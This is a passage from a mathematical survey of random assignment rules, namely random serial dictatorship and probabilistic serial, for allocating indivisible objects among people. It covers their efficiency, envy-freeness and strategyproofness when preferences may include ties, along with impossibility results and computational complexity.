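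Random serial dictatorship is anonymous but not SD-envy-free. A rule can also be SD-envy-free without being anonymous. Suppose two agents have opposite strict rankings of a and b. Tossing a fair coin and giving each agent her favourite are both SD-envy-free. A rule that gives each agent her favourite when agent 1 prefers a, but tosses a coin when agent 2 prefers a, therefore causes no envy. It is not anonymous, because swapping the agents' rankings changes the method of assignment.

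### Envy after the draw

The conditions above concern the matrix or the rule. Decomposition envy-freeness, which Kawase and colleagues proposed in April 2026, concerns the lottery over deterministic assignments used to implement the matrix. It requires that, after the draw, no agent envies any other agent with probability greater than 1/2. A limit below 1/2 cannot always be met, because if two agents share a strict ranking, one of them always envies the other.

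SD-envy-freeness does not guarantee that every decomposition keeps each probability of envy at 1/2 or less, and weak SD-envy-freeness does not guarantee that any decomposition does. Kawase and colleagues give an example in which an agent who ranks a > b > c gets b for certain while another agent gets a with probability 0.9. The two lotteries are incomparable, but the first agent envies the second with probability 0.9. Conversely, the last matrix in the table has a decomposition that keeps every probability of envy at 1/2 or less, although agent 1 strictly envies agent 2 before the draw.

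Kawase and colleagues assume strict rankings, but their definition carries over to ties if an agent counts as envying another only when the other receives an object from a strictly better indifference class. The SD-envy-free matrix for the running profile has only one decomposition into deterministic assignments. It gives agents 1, 2 and 3 the objects (b, a, c) with probability 1/2, (b, c, a) with probability 1/4 and (c, b, a) with probability 1/4. Agents 2 and 3 each envy the other with probability 1/2, and all other probabilities of envy are at most 1/4.

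For up to three agents, Kawase and colleagues prove that every SD-envy-free matrix has a decomposition of this kind, and the result extends to ties. They construct the decomposition from the matrix alone, and their bound for each agent uses only her own inequalities, so it still applies to agents with strict rankings when others report ties. Agents who report ties are safe under any decomposition:

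- An agent who reports {a,b} > c feels envy only when she holds c, which happens with probability at most 1/3.
- An agent who reports a > {b,c} envies another only when the other holds a. Her own chance of a is at least as high as the other's, so the other's is at most 1/2.
- An agent who is indifferent among all three objects never envies anyone.

Kawase and colleagues also prove the result for any number of agents when there are at most two different rankings among them, both strict. For four agents with strict rankings, a computer search found a suitable decomposition of every matrix that probabilistic serial produces. It is still unknown whether every SD-envy-free matrix has such a decomposition, even for strict rankings.

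## Strategyproofness, and what is impossible even without ties

The tests of efficiency and fairness all use the reported rankings. If students gain by misreporting, a matrix can pass every test under the reported rankings and still fail under their true rankings.

Under a strategyproof rule, an agent's best report is her true ranking, for every utility function that fits that ranking and whatever the other agents report. Donthu, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Assignment Rules*, trace the definition to Gibbard (1977).

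Weak strategyproofness rules out a lie only if its lottery strictly dominates the truthful one, so an agent may still gain by lying under some utilities. The weak and strong versions are equivalent for an agent with two indifference classes, because SD ranks every pair of lotteries for her. An agent who is indifferent among all objects can never gain by lying.

### Lies that ties make possible

On the strict domain, an agent can lie only by reordering objects. When agents can report ties, she can also report a false tie, break a true one, or move an object from one indifference class to another.

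A student can gain by inventing a tie under a rule like Harvard's 1977 procedure. Suppose the rule satisfies as many best-class requests as it can and settles the rest by lot, and three students all rank a > b > c. If all report truthfully, each has an equal chance of every room. If student 1 instead reports {a,b} > c, the rule can satisfy two requests by giving her b and one of the others a, so she is certain to get b. If her utilities for a, b and c are 10, 9 and 0, her expected utility rises from 6.3 to 9. The rule is therefore not strategyproof, but this example does not violate the weak version, because the lie removes her chance of getting a.

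Under extended probabilistic serial, an agent can gain by breaking a true tie in her report. In the running profile, agent 1 gets a or b with probability 3/4 if she reports truthfully. If she instead reports a > b > c, as in Katta and Sethuraman's example, that probability rises to 5/6, so the rule is not even weakly strategyproof.

If a rule first serves the agents with the fewest objects in their best class, an agent can gain by moving an object down a class. Suppose agent 1's true ranking is {a,b} > c, agent 2 reports a > {b,c} and agent 3 reports b > {a,c}. If agent 1 reports truthfully, agents 2 and 3 take a and b, and she gets c. By reporting a > {b,c}, she competes with agent 2 on equal terms and gets a with probability 1/2.

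Ties also increase the number of inequalities needed to check that a rule is strategyproof. With three objects and the other agents' reports fixed, the strict domain requires 60 (6 true rankings × 5 lies × 2 values of Fk), while the full domain requires 216.

### What a strategyproof rule must hold fixed

Most of the impossibility proofs rest on one consequence of strategyproofness. A top set of a report is its best indifference class, the union of its best two classes, and so on. If two reports share a top set S, an agent must get the same total probability of S from either report. Otherwise, an agent whose true ranking gives the lower total would gain, under some utilities, by submitting the other.

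On the strict domain, when an agent swaps two neighbouring objects in her ranking, her chances of getting each of the other objects must therefore stay the same. Mennle and Seuken (2016), in *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*, split this requirement into two conditions, one for the objects above the swapped pair and one for those below. A third condition requires the swap either to change nothing or to raise her chance of the object she moved up. The three conditions together are equivalent to strategyproofness.

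### Ex post efficiency against envy-freeness

Nesterov proves that, with three or more agents, no rule is ex post efficient, strategyproof and SD-envy-free. The proof for three agents needs only two profiles.

| | Report | Chances of a, b, c | Chances if agent 3 reports a > b > c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a > b > c | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |
| Agent 2 | a > c > b | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |
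| Agent 3 | b > a > c | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |

Efficiency and envy-freeness determine every entry. In the first profile, agent 3 never gets a, because whoever had b would swap with her, and agent 2 never gets b for a similar reason. Agents 1 and 2 must have equal chances of a, so each gets it with probability 1/2. Agent 2 therefore gets c with probability 1/2, and agents 1 and 3, who both rank c last, must split the other half of c equally. In the second profile, all three agents share a equally, agent 2 again never gets b, and agents 1 and 3 have the same ranking, so their rows are identical.

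{a,b} is a top set in both of agent 3's reports, but her chance of getting one of its objects rises from 3/4 to 5/6 when she lies. So no rule with the other two properties is strategyproof. To extend the proof to more agents, Nesterov gives each extra agent a favourite object that nobody else ranks first. An efficient rule must then give her that object, which leaves the same three-agent problem.

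Probabilistic serial (PS) produces these two matrices, so they also show how an agent can gain by lying under PS. In the truthful profile, agents 1 and 2 eat a until it runs out at time 1/2, while agent 3 eats b alone. Agent 1 then joins her on b, which runs out at time 3/4. If agent 3 starts with a instead, she gets a third of a, the object with the most competition, and b is still untouched when a runs out. If c is worth 0 to her, she gains from the lie when she values a more than 3/4 as much as b. With utilities of 1 for b and 0.9 for a, her expected utility rises from 0.75 to 0.8, but if a is worth only 0.5, it falls to about 0.67. The lie doesn't violate weak strategyproofness because it lowers her chance of b from 3/4 to 1/2.

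Random serial dictatorship (RSD) gives agent 3 a or b with probability 5/6 in both profiles, so she gains nothing by lying. But in the truthful profile, agent 1 gets a or b with probability only 2/3. If agent 1 likes a and b almost equally, she envies agent 3.

### Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more agents, no SD-efficient and strategyproof rule treats equals equally. Their theorem requires a stronger form of efficiency than Nesterov's and a much weaker form of fairness.

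The theorem can be proved with four agents and three rankings:

- R: a > b > c > d
- Q: a > b > d > c
- S: d > b > a > c

Suppose a rule has all three properties. An agent who switches between R and Q keeps her chances of a and b, because R and Q share the top sets {a} and {a,b}. An agent who switches between Q and S keeps her chance of c, because both put c last. The proof tracks the chances of c.

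| Reports of agents 1 to 4 | Chances of c |
|---|---|
| R, R, Q, Q | agents 3 and 4: 0 |
| R, R, Q, S | agent 3: 1/3 |
| R, R, S, S | agents 3 and 4: 1/3 each; agents 1 and 2: 1/6 each |
| R, Q, S, S | agent 2: 1/6 |
| R, S, S, S | agents 2, 3 and 4: 1/6 each; agent 1: 1/2 |

If all four agents report R, each gets every object with probability 1/4. If agents 3 and 4 then switch to Q one at a time, each keeps her 1/4 chance of a and of b, and equal treatment keeps the other agents' chances of a and b at 1/4 too. Every agent then has a total chance of 1/2 of getting c or d. Agents 1 and 2 prefer c and agents 3 and 4 prefer d, so SD-efficiency requires that only agents 1 and 2 get c and only agents 3 and 4 get d.

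Now agent 4 changes to S, and her chance of c stays at 0. If she had any chance of a or b, somebody else would have a chance of d and be willing to trade it, so she gets d for certain. To find agent 3's chance of c, suppose first that she reports R. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all rank d last, so agent 4 again gets d for certain, and the other three each get a, b and c with probability 1/3. When agent 3 changes to Q, she keeps her chances of a and b, and agent 4 still gets d, so agent 3 gets c with probability 1/3.

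Agent 3 keeps her 1/3 chance of c when she changes her report to S. Agent 4 now has the same ranking as she does, so agent 4 also gets c with probability 1/3, which leaves 1/6 each for agents 1 and 2. Agents 1 and 2 never get d, because they rank it last and the other two rank it first, so each of them gets a or b with probability 5/6.

Next, agent 2 changes to Q and keeps that 5/6. Her remaining 1/6 must all be c. If any of it were d, agents 3 and 4 could not fill their rows with c and d alone, so one of them would hold some a or b and would trade it to her for d. She keeps this 1/6 of c when she changes to S. By equal treatment, agents 3 and 4 then also get 1/6 of c each, so agent 1 must get c with probability 1/2.

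We can also reach the last profile from the one where everyone reports S and has a 1/4 chance of each object. If agent 1 changes to Q, she keeps her 1/4 chance of c. She has no chance of b or d, because she would trade any such chance for another agent's chance of a, so she gets a with probability 3/4. If she then changes to R, she keeps that 3/4, which leaves at most 1/4 for c. This contradicts the 1/2 above.

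RSD avoids the contradiction in the first row of the table, where it gives agents 3 and 4 each a 1/12 chance of c and so leaves a possible trade with agents 1 and 2 unmade.

The proof applies strategyproofness only to common top sets. Donthu and colleagues report that Chun and Yun (2020) proved the theorem from that condition alone, and Mennle and Seuken likewise show that the third of their conditions is unnecessary. The rankings in the proof are also single-peaked along the line d, b, a, c: each agent likes objects less the further they lie from her favourite on either side. The impossibility therefore remains when reports are restricted to single-peaked rankings, as Kasajima showed in 2013. Chang and Chun (2016), in *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible objects when agents have single-peaked preferences*, find that it remains even if all agents have the same favourite.

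Nesterov proves two variants, also for four or more agents. No SD-efficient and strategyproof rule is weakly SD-envy-free, and none is at least as good for everyone as equal division. RSD meets the equal-division bound, so any rule that dominates it does too. Improving RSD's matrices by trading until they are SD-efficient therefore always sacrifices strategyproofness.

The problem remains even when agents report numerical utilities. Zhou proved in 1990 that no strategyproof rule based on utilities is ex ante efficient and treats equals equally, as Shende and Purohit recount in *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation* (2020).

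### From strict rankings to all weak orders

All these impossibilities also hold on the full domain. A rule defined for every weak order is also defined for profiles without ties, so if it had the three properties everywhere, it would have them on the strict domain too. The two readings of equal treatment agree there, since equal class totals mean identical rows when nobody reports a tie. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (2016) uses the same reasoning to extend assignment results to voting, where the alternatives are whole assignments.

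This reasoning does not apply to positive results, because a rule can have good properties on strict rankings but no equally good extension to ties. The main rules compare as follows on strict rankings.

| Rule | Efficiency | Fairness | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS | SD-efficient | SD-envy-free | weakly strategyproof |
| RSD | ex post efficient | equal treatment, weakly SD-envy-free | strategyproof |
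| Serial dictatorship in a fixed order | SD-efficient | not even equal treatment | strategyproof |
| Equal division | not even ex post efficient | SD-envy-free | strategyproof |

RSD keeps its strategyproofness with ties if it handles them carefully, while PS loses even the weak version.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that, for three agents, RSD is the only strategyproof and ex post efficient rule that treats equals equally. Whether this also holds for larger problems remained open until Basteck and Ehlers (2025), in *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment*, found other such rules that are not welfare-equivalent to RSD.

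### Strategyproof and envy-free rules

An organiser who insists on both strategyproofness and envy-freeness has to give up a lot of efficiency. When no two agents have the same favourite, the only efficient assignment gives everyone her first choice. Shende and Purohit prove that, with three or more agents, no strategyproof and SD-envy-free rule always chooses this assignment.

They also show that such rules can do better than equal division. They start from equal shares and let each pair of agents exchange probability according to their two reports alone. A simple rule of this kind gives agent i object x with probability

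1/n + (sum of all agents' ranks for x − n × i's own rank for x) / (n(n − 1)²),

where rank 1 is best. Tied objects can share their average rank, so the formula also works for weak orders. In the running profile, agent 1's ranks for a, b and c are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and the rule gives this matrix.

| | Report | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | {a,b} > c | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Agent 2 | a > b > c | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
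| Agent 3 | a > c > b | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

An agent's total chance of receiving an object from a set rises as the sum of her ranks for the objects in it falls. A truthful report minimizes that sum for each of her true top sets, so lying cannot help her. No other agent can have a smaller sum for any of these sets, so she envies nobody. But agent 1 holds a, which she could trade to agent 2 for b without becoming worse off.

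Basteck and Ehlers (2021), in *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment*, study n ≥ 3 agents with strict rankings and n objects, where every agent receives an object. When all the agents have different favourites, a strategyproof and SD-envy-free rule can guarantee each agent her favourite with probability at most 2/n, and this bound is tight. It equals 2/3 for three agents, 1/2 for four and 2% for a hundred. Such a rule also cannot guarantee a Pareto-efficient outcome with probability above 2/n at every profile.

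Their rule reaches the limit by picking one agent at random, giving that agent her favourite object and assigning the other objects at random. When the favourites differ, each agent gets hers with probability 2/n, of which 1/n comes from being picked and (n − 1)/n × 1/(n − 1) = 1/n from the random assignment when someone else is picked. An agent's report matters only if she is picked, so she has no reason to lie. But RSD gives every agent a lottery that dominates this one. The rule removes envy by making even the agents who would envy others under RSD worse off, which Basteck and Ehlers call rather unsatisfactory.

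### Letting objects go to waste

The limit rises if the rule may leave objects unassigned. Strategyproofness and envy-freeness still require every agent to have the same total chance of getting an object, and this total must be the same at every profile. Envy-freeness makes the totals equal across agents. Strategyproofness keeps an agent's total fixed when that agent's report changes, because the set of all objects is a top set of every report.

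For three agents, Basteck and Ehlers construct a strategyproof and envy-free rule that gives each agent her favourite with probability 17/18 whenever the favourites differ, and does the same for an agent whose favourite everyone else ranks last. No such rule can guarantee more than 17/18 in both cases. Each agent receives nothing with probability 1/18. If all three have the same ranking, the rule always assigns the best and worst objects and discards the middle one with probability 1/6. The highest possible guarantee for profiles with different favourites never rises as the number of agents grows, but how far it falls is unknown.

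Basteck and Ehlers prove that, when there are three or more agents and they may refuse objects, any strategyproof and SD-envy-free rule is wasteful, meaning that it sometimes leaves an agent with nothing while an object she would accept lies unused.

Basteck and Ehlers return to waste in their August 2026 paper, this time without requiring envy-freeness. With at least four agents and three objects, they consider any rule that is strategyproof, ex post efficient and treats equals equally. At some profile, the rule leaves an agent without an object with probability at least 1/6, and leaves an object she would accept unassigned with probability at least 1/6. The two need not happen in the same draw. Under RSD, this profile reaches the bound:

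| | Acceptable objects, best first |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a, c |
| Agent 2 | b, c |
| Agent 3 | b, a |
| Agent 4 | b, a |

In 4 of the 24 orders, agents 1 and 2 choose first and take a and b, and c goes unused because neither of the other agents wants it. In another 4 orders, such as 4, 3, 2, 1, the others take all three objects and agent 1 gets nothing. Each outcome is efficient, but agent 1 gets nothing with probability 1/6 and c goes unused with probability 1/6.

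With four agents or with three objects, RSD's worst case is 1/6, the lowest of any rule in this class. Other rules with the same properties reach 5/24. A random version of deferred acceptance, in which each object ranks the agents in its own random order and keeps the best applicant so far, stays below 1/6 for four agents and three objects. But it is not ex post efficient, and it violates Basteck and Ehlers's fairness condition for agents with the same ranking whose acceptable sets differ by one object.

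## Random serial dictatorship with ties

When nobody reports a tie, random serial dictatorship (RSD) is easy to run because each student in turn takes her favourite remaining room. A student who reports ties may have several favourites, and her choice among them can affect what later students get.

### Taking any favourite

Suppose agent 1, who reports {a,b} > c in the running profile, takes a whenever it is free. In the orders 1-2-3 and 1-3-2 she takes a, agent 2 gets b and agent 3 gets c, and this assignment is dominated. Averaging over all six orders gives this matrix.

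| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Agent 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

If agent 1 tosses a coin between a and b instead, the probability of a dominated assignment falls only from 1/3 to 1/6. Sandholtz and Tai call this version naive serial dictatorship. They report that graduating midshipmen at the US Naval Academy choose their first ships this way, though a midshipman may well be indifferent between two ships of the same class.

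### Keeping every option open

The correct procedure puts off the choice between tied objects. It starts from the set of all assignments. Each agent in turn keeps only the assignments that give her an object from the best indifference class she can still get, and the college then carries out any one of the remaining assignments.

*The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz, Brandt and Brill, 2013) defines random serial dictatorship (RSD) for collective decisions in general. When voters have no ties, RSD is the same as random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and adopts her favourite. If she has several favourites, the next voter chooses among them, and so on. Assignment is the special case in which the alternatives are whole assignments and each agent is indifferent among all those that give her the same object. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship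 to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to ties is both efficient before the draw and strategyproof. RSD is strategyproof but only ex post efficient.

Under the order 1-3-2 in the running profile, agent 1 keeps the four assignments that give her a or b. Only one of these gives a to agent 3, so agent 3 keeps that one, and agent 2 gets c. The table lists the objects that agents 1, 2 and 3 get under each order.

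| Order | Agent 1 takes a if it is free | Keeping every option open |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | a, b, c | b, a, c |
| 1-3-2 | a, b, c | b, c, a |
| 2-1-3 | b, a, c | b, a, c |
| 2-3-1 | b, a, c | b, a, c |
| 3-1-2 | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| 3-2-1 | c, b, a | c, b, a |

Averaging the right-hand column gives the RSD matrix used in earlier sections, with rows (0, 5/6, 1/6), (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). Agent 1 is as well off as under the naive version, and agent 3 is better off. Agent 2 may be worse off. Her chance of a rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but her chance of c, her last choice, rises from 1/6 to 1/3. With utilities 10, 9 and 0 for a, b and c, her expected utility falls from about 7.8 to 6.5. The loss comes from the order 1-3-2, in which agent 3 chooses before agent 2 and therefore gets a.

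Running the naive version and then repairing the result with trading cycles gives a rule that is efficient after every draw but not strategyproof. In the order 1-3-2, the only available trade is a swap between agents 1 and 2, which gives a to agent 2 although agent 3 chose before her. Agent 3 therefore gets a with probability only 1/3. She could raise this to 1/2 by reporting a > b > c, because in the order 1-3-2 she would then hold b and make the swap herself.

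### Finding the outcome quickly

A hundred agents have about 10^158 possible assignments, so a program cannot list them all. *Size versus truthfulness in the House Allocation problem* (Krysta, Manlove and colleagues, 2014) gives a method that stores only one provisional assignment and, for each agent already served, the indifference class from which she is guaranteed an object.

When agent i's turn comes, the software checks her best indifference class first. If an object in it is free, she takes it. Otherwise the software looks for a chain in which i takes an object in that class from agent j, j moves to another object in the class she was promised, perhaps displacing a third agent, and so on until somebody moves to a free object. If there is such a chain, everybody on it moves, and i is promised an object from the class. If there is none, the software checks her next class in the same way.

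In the order 1-2-3, agent 1 may provisionally hold a. Agent 2 then asks for a, so agent 1 moves to b. In the order 3-2-1, agent 3 holds a and agent 2 holds b when agent 1's turn comes. Neither can move within her promised class, so agent 1 gets c.

If agent i can receive an object from the class under test while every earlier agent receives one from her promised class, the search will find a way to do it. Let M be an assignment that does this. Agent i asks for her object in M. If agent j holds that object, j asks for her own object in M, and so on. No agent appears twice, because M gives different agents different objects and i holds nothing yet, so the chain must end at a free object.

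The running time grows at most in proportion to n² times the size of the largest indifference class, plus the total length of the rankings. For 100 agents who are indifferent among 100 objects, that is on the order of a million steps.

Sandholtz and Tai describe the same rule for a live event. Each participant claims a set of tied objects, and the organiser guarantees her one of them. When the claims of any k participants together cover exactly k objects, the organiser withdraws those objects. For example, if the first participant claims {a,b,c}, the second claims b and the third claims {a,c}, all three objects have been withdrawn, though nobody has yet decided who gets a.

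### Efficiency, class totals and strategyproofness

For a fixed order, each agent's object comes from the same indifference class in every surviving assignment, because at her turn she discarded all assignments that gave her an object from a worse class. The college can therefore carry out any surviving assignment without changing anyone's class totals, either for that order or after averaging over the orders. Individual entries can still depend on which assignment it carries out. For example, if agents 1 and 2 both report {a,b} > c and agent 3 ranks c first, the software may always give a to agent 1 or always give it to agent 2.

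Every assignment that survives to the end is Pareto-efficient. Suppose another assignment dominated a survivor, and let i be the first agent in the order who strictly prefers it. Every agent before i is indifferent between the two, so both were still in the set at i's turn. She would then have discarded the survivor, which is a contradiction. RSD with ties is therefore ex post efficient, provided that the college carries out one of the surviving assignments and does not draw one from a new decomposition of the averaged matrix.

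Krysta and colleagues also prove the converse: every efficient assignment survives in some order. A short proof builds the order one agent at a time, always adding someone to whom the given assignment gives the best class she can still get. If at some point no remaining agent qualifies, each of them could do better without changing the classes of those already served. Starting from the object that one of them would receive, we follow the resulting moves, as in the chains above, until they reach an object held by a remaining agent, and then repeat from her. With finitely many agents, these paths close into a trading cycle, so the assignment was not efficient. In the running profile, all three efficient assignments occur, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

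The rule is strategyproof. For any fixed order, the set of assignments left when agent i's turn comes depends only on earlier agents' reports. If she reports truthfully, she gets an object from the best class that any assignment in this set can give her. Lying cannot do better, because the final assignment comes from the same set. So for every k, a truthful report maximizes the number of orders in which she gets an object from her k best classes, and her truthful lottery dominates any she could get by lying.

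The proof shows that agents can't gain by lying, but not that they gain by reporting ties. In the running profile, agent 1 gets a or b with probability 5/6 whether she reports {a,b} > c or a > b > c. The second report produces the naive matrix, which agent 2 prefers if her utilities are 10, 9 and 0. The two could agree on the lie, and agent 2 would gain without agent 1 losing. Sandholtz and Tai note that groups can manipulate serial dictatorship with ties, and cite a 2002 theorem of Ehlers that no Pareto-efficient rule avoids this when agents can be indifferent. Listing ties also takes effort, so Sandholtz and Tai suggest paying the midshipmen perhaps $50 for each extra ship they list as equally good.

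### Which fairness properties survive

Equal treatment of equals holds for class totals: if agents i and j report the same ranking, they have the same total probability of receiving an object from each indifference class. Swapping i and j in any order gives an equally likely order with the same sequence of reports, so i gets in one order the class that j gets in the other. Their rows are also identical if the college chooses among the surviving assignments without regard to names.

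The same pairing shows that two agents who share only their first k classes have equal totals for each of those classes. In a given position, one of them gets an object from a shared class exactly when the other would, and until then their rankings don't affect anyone else.

The strong equal-division bound also holds with ties. Suppose an agent's k best classes contain s objects. If she is among the first s agents in the order, fewer than s objects are provisionally taken when her turn comes, so at least one of these s objects is free and she gets an object from her k best classes. She is among the first s agents with probability s/n, so she gets such an object with probability at least s/n, as the bound requires.

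Bogomolnaia and Moulin observed that RSD is weakly SD-envy-free for strict rankings, as recounted in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* (Brandt, Greger and Romen, 2023). No proof for rankings with ties seems to have been published. The running profile satisfies the property, but one profile does not prove it in general. With strict rankings, no one who chooses after an agent can receive her favourite object, but with ties both may receive objects from her best class, and how she rates the other's lottery can depend on which survivor the college picks. RSD fails the strong version of envy-freeness even without ties, though *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (2026) bounds the envy.

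### Easy to draw, hard to compute

To assign its rooms, a college only has to draw one random order and run the procedure once. Calculating each student's chances in advance is much harder. The definition averages over all n! orders of n students, which is 6 orders for three students but about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty.

Aziz and colleagues show that computing an agent's probability of getting a given object is #P-complete. That makes it as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The hardness does not come from ties, since it holds for strict rankings, but the idea of their proof is clearest with ties. Suppose agent i's favourite is h, and every other agent has a best class that does not contain h, with h alone in second place. Agent i gets h exactly when the agents before her can all receive objects from their best classes at once. Otherwise, the first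 agent who cannot do so takes h. If s_j is the number of groups of j other agents who can all be satisfied together, then

probability that i gets h = (1/n!) × the sum over j of s_j × j! × (n − j − 1)!.

Adding copies of agent i, along with objects that everyone ranks last, changes the factorials but not the s_j. Using 0, 1, ..., n − 1 copies gives n linear equations, which determine all n counts. A fast method for computing RSD probabilities would therefore also count these groups quickly, which is a #P-complete problem.

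Aziz and colleagues write this formula for strict rankings, where it can fail. Suppose agent 1 ranks x > y > h and agent 2 ranks x > h > y. Some assignment gives both agents something better than h, but if agent 1 goes first, she takes x and agent 2 takes h. Saban and Sethuraman (2013) prove the result for strict rankings separately in *The Complexity of Computing the Random Priority Allocation Matrix*, so it still holds.

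Saban and Sethuraman also show that it is NP-complete to decide whether an agent has any chance of getting a given object. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation of that chance to within, say, a factor of two, since it would have to return zero exactly when the true probability is zero. A computer can quickly check whether a given complete assignment can occur, because it only has to test the assignment for trading cycles. Deciding whether an agent can get an object is harder because it means determining whether, among a vast number of assignments, there is one that gives the agent the object and can occur.

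Simulation is enough for most practical purposes. With 10,000 random orders, the standard error of each estimated probability is at most half a percentage point, although a one-in-a-million probability will usually be estimated as zero. *Parametrized Algorithms for Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz and Mestre, 2014) gives algorithms that compute exact probabilities efficiently when there are few objects or few distinct rankings among the agents.

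### Is it the only such rule?

With strict rankings, RSD is the only rule for three agents and three objects that satisfies ex post efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment of equals. Basteck and Ehlers gave other rules that satisfy all three properties whenever there are at least five agents and at least five objects. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) settled the remaining sizes in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*. They assume at least two agents and two objects, and that everyone prefers any object to nothing.

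| Agents | Objects | Do the three properties single out RSD? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | any number | yes |
| 4 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | any other number | no |
| 5 or more | any number | no |

Researchers long focused on the case of four agents and four objects, and first resolved it by computer. Brandt and colleagues showed that, for n agents, it would be enough to prove that a certain matrix has rank n² × (n!)^n, which is about 5.3 million for n = 4 and over 600 billion for n = 5. Earlier versions of their paper reported a computer proof for up to five agents, but they withdrew it because they doubted the program. Basteck and Ehlers's rules show that the claim for five agents was false.

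Ben Zaquen and Holzman explain where the other rules come from. At some profiles, RSD leaves slack in the conditions that strategyproofness places on swaps of neighbouring objects, so its probabilities can be adjusted slightly without violating any of them.

Bounded invariance is a further natural condition, under which an agent who changes her ranking only below some object x does not affect anyone's chance of x. Ben Zaquen and Holzman find that adding it still does not make RSD unique in large enough problems. Basteck and Ehlers do prove something weaker than uniqueness, that no strategyproof and boundedly invariant rule dominates RSD.

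Combined with efficiency and fairness, either of two stronger incentive conditions does single out RSD for any number of agents. Pycia and Troyan (2024), in *The Random Priority Mechanism is Uniquely Simple, Efficient, and Fair*, use obvious strategyproofness. In a procedure where agents act in turn, this requires that whenever an agent is called on, the worst result of acting on her true ranking is at least as good as the best result of doing anything else. They show that any such procedure that is Pareto-efficient and symmetric between agents gives the same lottery as RSD. Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, instead requires that an assignment never become less likely when every agent comes to rank her object in it at least as high as before. RSD is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with ex post efficiency and equal treatment.

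### Uniqueness when agents report ties

All these theorems assume strict rankings, and none extends automatically to ties. For sizes where RSD is unique on the strict domain, a rule for all weak orders must agree with it when nobody reports a tie, but could differ when someone does. For sizes where other rules exist on the strict domain, those rules might have no strategyproof extension to ties, so RSD could be unique on the full domain. Whether RSD is unique when ties are allowed seems to be an open question.

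RSD with ties is still obviously strategyproof if the college calls agents one at a time and lets each claim a set of available objects. A truthful claim guarantees an agent an object from her best available class, and no other claim can give her a better one. It is not known whether this condition still singles out RSD. Basteck's condition would need restating, because it concerns the probability of one particular assignment, and with ties that probability may depend on which surviving assignment the college chooses.

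At least in the running profile, any mechanism with the three original properties gives the same matrix as RSD. Ex post efficiency allows only the assignments (b, a, c), (b, c, a) and (c, b, a).

To find the probability of the first assignment, suppose agent 2 reported a > c > b, the same ranking as agent 3. Efficiency would then always give b to agent 1, and equal treatment would give agents 2 and 3 each a 1/2 chance of getting a. Agent 2's best class is {a} in both reports, so strategyproofness requires her to get a with probability 1/2 in the running profile too. She gets a only in (b, a, c), so that assignment has probability 1/2.

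For the third, suppose agent 1 reported a > b > c, the same ranking as agent 2. If agent 3 also reported this ranking, each agent would get a with probability 1/3. Agent 3 must therefore keep that 1/3 when she reports a > c > b, and agents 1 and 2 share the rest of a equally. Under efficiency, agent 3 never gets b, so agents 1 and 2 also share b equally, and agent 1 gets a or b with probability 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6. Since {a, b} is also a top set of her true ranking, she gets a or b with the same probability in the running profile, and c with probability 1/6. She gets c only in (c, b, a), so that assignment has probability 1/6, which leaves 1/3 for (b, c, a).

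## Probabilistic serial with ties

Under probabilistic serial (PS), all agents choose at the same time, rather than one after another as in random serial dictatorship (RSD). Each object counts as one unit of probability. From time 0 to time 1, every agent eats her best remaining object at speed 1, moving on to her next best when it runs out. Her probability of getting an object is the share of it she has eaten. In the four-agent profile where RSD was not SD-efficient, agents 1 and 2 finish a at time 1/2 while agents 3 and 4 finish b. Then agents 1 and 2 share c, and agents 3 and 4 share d, which gives the equal-sharing matrix that dominated RSD. Katta and Sethuraman trace the procedure to a scheduling problem studied by Crès and Moulin, in which everyone wants the earliest slot but has her own deadline.

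An agent who reports {a,b} > c could eat a, eat b, or divide her time between them, and her choice affects the other agents' chances. Katta and Sethuraman remark that each of the three options can be the only correct one, even if hers is the only tie in the profile.

### Breaking the tie in advance

The running profile shows what happens if the software breaks agent 1's tie and then runs plain PS. The rows list the probabilities of a, b and c.

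| Agent 1's stored ranking | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |
| b > a > c | 0, 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

If ties are broken in the order a > b > c, all three agents eat a until it runs out at time 1/3. Agents 1 and 2 then share b until time 5/6 while agent 3 eats c, and all three share the rest of c. The result contains a trading cycle because agent 1, who likes a and b equally, could swap some a for some of the b held by agent 2, who prefers a.

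Trading afterwards does not fix this. In the only possible trade, agent 1 gives her whole 1/3 chance of a to agent 2, who then gets a with probability 2/3. Agent 3 also likes a best and still gets it with probability 1/3, so she envies agent 2.

With the order b > a > c, agent 1 starts by eating b and leaves a to the other two agents. The result has no trading cycle and is the SD-envy-free matrix from earlier sections.

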